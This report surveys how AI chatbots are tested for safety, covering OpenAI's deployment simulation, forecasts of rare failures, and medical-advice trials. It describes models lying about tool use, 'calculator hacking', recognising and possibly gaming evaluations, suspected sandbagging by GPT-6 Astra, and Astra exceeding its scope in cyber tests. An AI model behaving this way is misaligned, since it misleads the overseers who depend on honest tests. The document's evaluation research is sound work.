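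The estimates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare that a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with automated judges of attacks. If 0.05% of users really showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would flag 0.145% of all users, nearly three times the true share. A detector that missed many people could instead make the estimate too low. The estimates also count people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

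Even so, they show why an average can look fine while a product fails its most vulnerable users. If a vulnerable group made up 0.15% of users and an update turned all of them from approving to disapproving, overall approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. A rise of 0.2 points among everyone else would more than offset that. Many people in the vulnerable group might also approve of a sycophantic model.

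### Testing for distress and dependence

OpenAI published new tests along with those estimates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the first version on 15 August 2025, before its new tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies existed, and the second on 3 October. It then ran the new tests on both. Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o.

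| Subject | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, August version | October version | Undesired replies, October version compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

The two middle columns come from automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and the last column comes from clinicians' ratings of about 1,800 replies in total.

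The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. When a second model that is no better overall is tested on the cases a first model failed, it will usually score higher than the first, because some of the first model's failures were due to chance. Because OpenAI selected difficult cases, the August scores also do not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of ordinary conversations about severe symptoms, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way.

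The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of a real improvement, though a smaller one. The clinicians came from a network that OpenAI had set up. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements, and some of that agreement was due to chance.

OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real use had fallen by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave no rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how many undesired replies remained. The update made some other results slightly worse. On a set of factual questions, the share of answers containing made-up information rose from 49% to 52%, which is a reason to repeat the whole set of tests after a change aimed at one problem.

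Long conversations need their own tests. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in them. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 would be 39%. In practice, each reply depends on the earlier conversation, so a model that has gone along with a delusion once may be more likely to do so again, which a test made of single questions would miss.

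For its October release, OpenAI assembled long conversations from realistic situations in which the model was likely to fail, and reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. That is encouraging for such a hard test, but it doesn't show what happens when someone returns day after day. OpenAI was still researching how to make a model respond properly if a user mentioned suicide in one chat and then started another. The company said it would include emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI also replays real conversations through a new model before release, which can show how the model would respond in situations that test writers have not imagined.

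Testers also need to consider who is reading the reply. Kempermann and colleagues found that answers safe for a generic user could be unsafe for a highly vulnerable one, and the model often lacks the information to tell them apart. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company has since said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This figure has the same weakness as the A/B test, because a small group who talk to ChatGPT for hours would barely affect the average.

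OpenAI's tests score replies but do not measure how they affect users. A reply that clinicians prefer is probably better for the user, but researchers would have to follow users for weeks or months to find out whether they became more isolated or sought the help that ChatGPT recommended.

### The lawsuits

According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, most of the roughly dozen private suits filed against OpenAI by April 2026 allege that it released GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. If that is true, withdrawing the April 2025 update returned users to a milder version of the same problem. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced the first suit by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit alleges that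 OpenAI hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 account of the sycophantic update.

That same month, a coalition of 42 states demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

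Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarize the complaints, which share many passages. The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and that it released one model after another without enough safety testing. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. No court has ruled on these claims.

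OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, predicts that the company will argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used it.

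The second argument has some force. When more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, some will come to harm whatever ChatGPT writes, so a death after a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. But a product can make an existing crisis worse, and OpenAI wrote that the April update raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The state cases may depend less on whether ChatGPT caused harm than on whether OpenAI was honest, because the eight states sued mainly under consumer protection laws. Judges and juries may have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. Internal test results and frank post-mortems would be central evidence, and using post-mortems this way might discourage other companies from publishing them.

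Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI block minors and get approval for each new model from a court-appointed evaluator. An outside evaluator would have less reason than OpenAI to favour a launch. But an evaluator who relied on the measurements OpenAI had in April 2025 could well have approved the sycophantic update, because the offline evaluation results were mostly good and the users in the trial liked it.

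## OpenAI's method for forecasting failure rates before release

OpenAI's checks missed the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 partly because none of them measured sycophancy. In June 2026 the company published a method, called deployment simulation, that does not depend on testers guessing the fault in advance. It replays real conversations, has an unreleased model write new replies, and counts how often those replies go wrong. OpenAI uses the counts to forecast how common each fault will be after release, and can later check the forecasts against production traffic, the conversations users have with the released model.

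### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
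3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
4. OpenAI adds any new fault to its list, settles on a fixed grading procedure for each fault, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

If a fault is common enough to appear in a random sample of real conversations, the sample can show how often it occurs in ordinary use, which red teaming and hand-written tests can't. Widening the search mostly takes more computing power, whereas expanding a conventional test requires people to write new prompts.

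The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would respond or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, although the sycophancy case makes this limitation look serious. The sampled conversations can already be many messages long, which may explain the result.

### How good the forecasts were

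The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the replies.

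The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business accounts, file attachments and the products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts don't apply to a bank's chatbot that runs on GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two forecasts that were easier to make. One came from an existing OpenAI test made of hard prompts, which are real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The other used each fault's rate in the previous model as the prediction for the new one.

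The simulation did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Both the simulation and the hard prompts could predict 27 changes, covering nine categories over three launches. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

Much of this gap comes from one category, extremism. The hard prompts about extremism drew no unsafe replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change at any of the three launches, and Williams and colleagues counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the hard prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. OpenAI learns which changes were large only after release, so before a launch it can't know which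 of its forecasts the 92% applies to.

A developer needs to know how common a fault will be, as well as whether it will increase. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of 1.5-fold in the forecast rates. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

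| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

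The simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It missed a 2.5-fold rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, a harm OpenAI had been trying to reduce since 2025.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, which is also too low but much closer.

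Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. For this comparison Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a loss:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample, and K is the number that showed the fault. The loss is lower when the real count is more likely under the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so if the simulation had no real advantage, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about two-thirds of the time.

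A few common faults largely determine this average, because an error of a given factor adds more to the loss for a common fault than for a rare one. Excluding made-up facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have made its deficit two and a half times as large. The result depends more clearly on how much the rates changed. The simulation did better than last month's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, where the new model behaved much like the old one and last month's rate was already a good forecast.

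Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the new forecasts could not have drawn on them. The team later corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation look better. After the correction, the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts at forecasting rates was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they had seen the results by then. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

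There is less evidence that the audit can find new faults. In hindsight, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI knows of no other new misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so the evidence is one success with one fairly common fault. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations then found nothing new. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times. A fault that occurs in 3 out of 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in that sample, and almost never fewer than ten, so under this assumption the audit can rule out new faults at least that common. It could have missed rarer ones.

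### Errors from the setup and errors from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones that the new model will have. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then match real use, so any remaining difference is environment error, which comes from the setup. Traffic error is the difference between replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and replaying GPT-5.4's, with the same model and setup. As ratios, they multiply:

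forecast ÷ real rate = traffic error × environment error

If the old conversations double the measured rate and the setup halves it, the forecast comes out right by luck.

Environment error caused most of the biggest misses. Without it, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. If they are right, this is good news, because OpenAI can fix its own software but can't control what users ask.

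Traffic error could be much larger in other settings. The four models were versions of one product over eight months, and a model with new abilities may attract new uses. People brought far more personal problems to ChatGPT in 2025 than a year earlier, so replaying the older conversations would have included too few of them. Using the most recent conversations should help. The rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

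### Simulating the tools

Environment error is hardest to avoid when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the damage the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model make up the tools' responses. This simulator gets four aids: the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when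 the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

GPT-5.4 misbehaved at roughly the same rates in the simulation as in real work at OpenAI. This is more reassuring than the simulator's success in fooling a judge, since a simulator could do that without forecasting well, particularly after the researchers had spent eight rounds tuning it against this kind of judge.

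### Forecasting from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

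Outside auditors also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. And because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, it may work less well for other companies' models. Even so, an auditor could use WildChat to roughly compare two chatbots without the developers' permission.

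### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The traditional tests included mathematics exams, coding tasks and tests for scheming, and GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

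Evaluation awareness could make tests greatly understate a model's failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of test cases, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.01%. In real use, where it mistakes 5.4% of conversations for tests, the rate will be 0.95%, nearly 100 times as high. Testers will also measure 0.95% if they use a simulation that the model mistakes for a test only 5.1% of the time.

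No one has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise reason about whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test, which checks for behaviour such as deception or cheating. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This gives testers a good reason to start from ordinary conversations when estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

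### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor graded each result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

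Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or higher and Astra received 34, a fall of 53% that is too large to be due to chance. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, finding none in this many tasks is still consistent with a rate as high as one in 18,000.

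OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the result as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. The system card more cautiously describes the simulation as an extra signal about risk inside OpenAI, and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the model differently.

One reason to doubt the improvement is that Astra seemed more aware of being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. This awareness alone can't explain the improvement if risky tasks were no more likely than others to arouse Astra's suspicion. Even if Astra had behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test and exactly like Sol otherwise, the number of flags would have fallen only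 from 73 to about 66. In case risky tasks did arouse more suspicion, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3 than Sol.

That check can't remove cases in which Astra suspected a test without mentioning it. OpenAI puts more weight on another result. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice flaws in a simulation that Sol misses.

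Other evaluators had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that Marcus Williams, the first author of the deployment simulation paper, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it disliked. Graders also depend on readable reasoning to detect many kinds of misbehaviour, and that reasoning is becoming less reliable. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* uses the phrase "exactly the scary combination" for a model that misbehaves less often but is better at hiding it.

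Tests on everyday tasks may also miss the worst behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of very difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, with actions that included attacks on simulated software projects. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated had influenced its behaviour.

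These results are compatible with OpenAI's. The Codex simulation is good evidence that Astra takes fewer objectionable actions than Sol in the kind of coding work OpenAI's staff do. It is weak evidence about how Astra behaves under unusual pressure, or about a model that behaves well because it suspects a test.

### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment simulation also can't find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million:

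1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

A tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for tail risks.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting the measured failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky and all failures occur in them. Failures would be 100 times as common in a sample of only risky conversations as in all traffic, so testers would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the overall rate. This works only if testers know which conversations are risky. It would also miss a failure that depends on a new ability that old conversations never use.

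A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because a prompt triggers it in only a few of the model's possible replies. Researchers have developed a forecasting method for rare prompts and a sampling method for rare replies.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model can reply differently each time it receives the same prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour being tested for. A tester who takes one reply per prompt sees only a pass or a fail. A prompt that fails once in 100 tries and one that fails once in a billion will both probably pass, but only the first should worry a developer much.

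If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. More often, a few prompts with unusually high failure probabilities account for most of the risk, so the method forecasts how high the largest probabilities will be as the number of prompts grows.

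Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. It is a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to lie close to a straight line when plotted against ln n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to larger values of n. This is the same as assuming a power law:

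−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The fitted line determines the constants C and k. In the invented example below, a tester has measured the values in the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of prompts, n | Score of the riskiest prompt | Its chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
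| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 |

The score rises by 0.69 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which here means taking the square root of the probability. A tester who took only one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures. The forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts were much further off. The method usually erred on the safe side, underestimating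 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

Generating thousands of replies to every prompt is expensive, so in most of these experiments the researchers instead computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A model's developer can do this without generating any replies, but a real harmful answer could take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected repeated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The method correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether the riskiest prompt would fail in more than half of its replies.

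The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. Attackers who learn from each refusal would break this assumption. The line also depends on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can tilt it, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would extend the line over twice as many orders of magnitude, and they have no data on whether it holds that far.

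### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The shortcut would be unnecessary if a single prompt's elicitation probability could be measured with less compute. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that testing a single reply to each request can be misleading. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to a small Llama model from Meta, with no tricks to get around its refusals. With one reply per request, they got harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 replies per request, they got at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

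The proposed method is importance sampling, which means sampling from a different source in which the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. They take k replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure probability as

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)

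For each reply xᵢ, h is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. P is the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, and U is the probability that the unsafe version would. The ratio P/U shrinks the contribution of harmful replies that the original model would almost never write.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version fails half the time. A tester who samples 500 replies from the original has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. In 500 replies from the unsafe version, the tester will see about 250. Their average weight will be 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's failure rate.

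In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

The method is unreliable if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. A kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces will usually be missing from the sample, and the estimate will be too low. When it does appear, its weight will be huge and the estimate may be far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the two models, or by letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of each reply. They also need access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside auditor of a commercial model usually does not. They tested the method only on single messages to fairly small models that do not reason before answering. Importance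 sampling also does not correct for a judge's false alarms, which can outnumber the real failures when those are rare.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would fail rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 on the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to trust, but the estimates for many other requests also shifted by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore has to measure many wordings and forecast from the whole set, as Jones and colleagues do. Angell and colleagues tried this with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions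 were accurate, but forecasting for a group little more than twice the size of the sample is much easier than forecasting for a popular product.

Another method may need even fewer samples. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small Qwen model with an unsafe version of it in varying proportions. As the share of the original model rose, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in roughly a straight line, so they could measure the rate in blends that failed often and extend the line to the original. The method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to identify which prompts would eventually draw a harmful answer, and it outperformed importance sampling on that task. However, they have no theoretical reason to expect a straight line, and it may not hold for other models or other kinds of failure.

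## Medical advice given to the public and to clinicians

Deployment simulation measures what a model writes, but the value of medical advice also depends on what people tell the model and what they do with its answer. Two large studies tested people and models together. Members of the public in Britain used chatbots to assess hypothetical symptoms and got no measurable benefit. Clinicians in Kenya made fewer errors treating real patients when a model checked their notes, although a later trial did not establish that their patients recovered better.

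### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

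The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the website of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Everyone chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each person handled up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

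The models did fairly well without human help. When researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. Guessing the level of care would have been right 20% of the time.

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of roughly 45%.

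The level of care matters more for safety than the diagnosis, because someone with a dangerous headache needs to get to hospital, where doctors can diagnose the cause. The chatbots made no detectable difference on the level-of-care measure. The margin of error for comparing two groups was about six percentage points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

### Where the information was lost

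Some of the loss happened because users did not give the models all the relevant information. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but 65.7% of the time in conversation with users. Llama 3 fell from 99.2% to 67.0% and Command R+ from 90.8% to 73.2%. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. One person with a gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Seven of the 16 mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

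Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

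The models made mistakes of their own. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) emphasises the chatbots' tendency to give "inaccurate and inconsistent information". In the haemorrhage case, though, only the second user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed. The first user still reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a doctor who heard that would have asked how the headache began.

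### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a subject while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, so it can't test whether a model will find out what is wrong with someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

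The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much better than real people did. Their choices were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one.

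The simulation did not even predict well which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. Real and simulated patients had the same text to read, but the simulated ones probably passed on more of it.

The trial differed from real life in that its participants were not ill or frightened and had a clear written account of their symptoms, which a sick person would have to put together alone. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

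### How AI Consult reached clinicians

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the work of clinical officers at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. These officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the clinics' care.

Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record so far to the model, along with Kenyan guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics can offer. The clinician sees one of three signals. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician still makes every decision. In one visit, a red pop-up led a clinician to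 remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

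Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so they were still very common.

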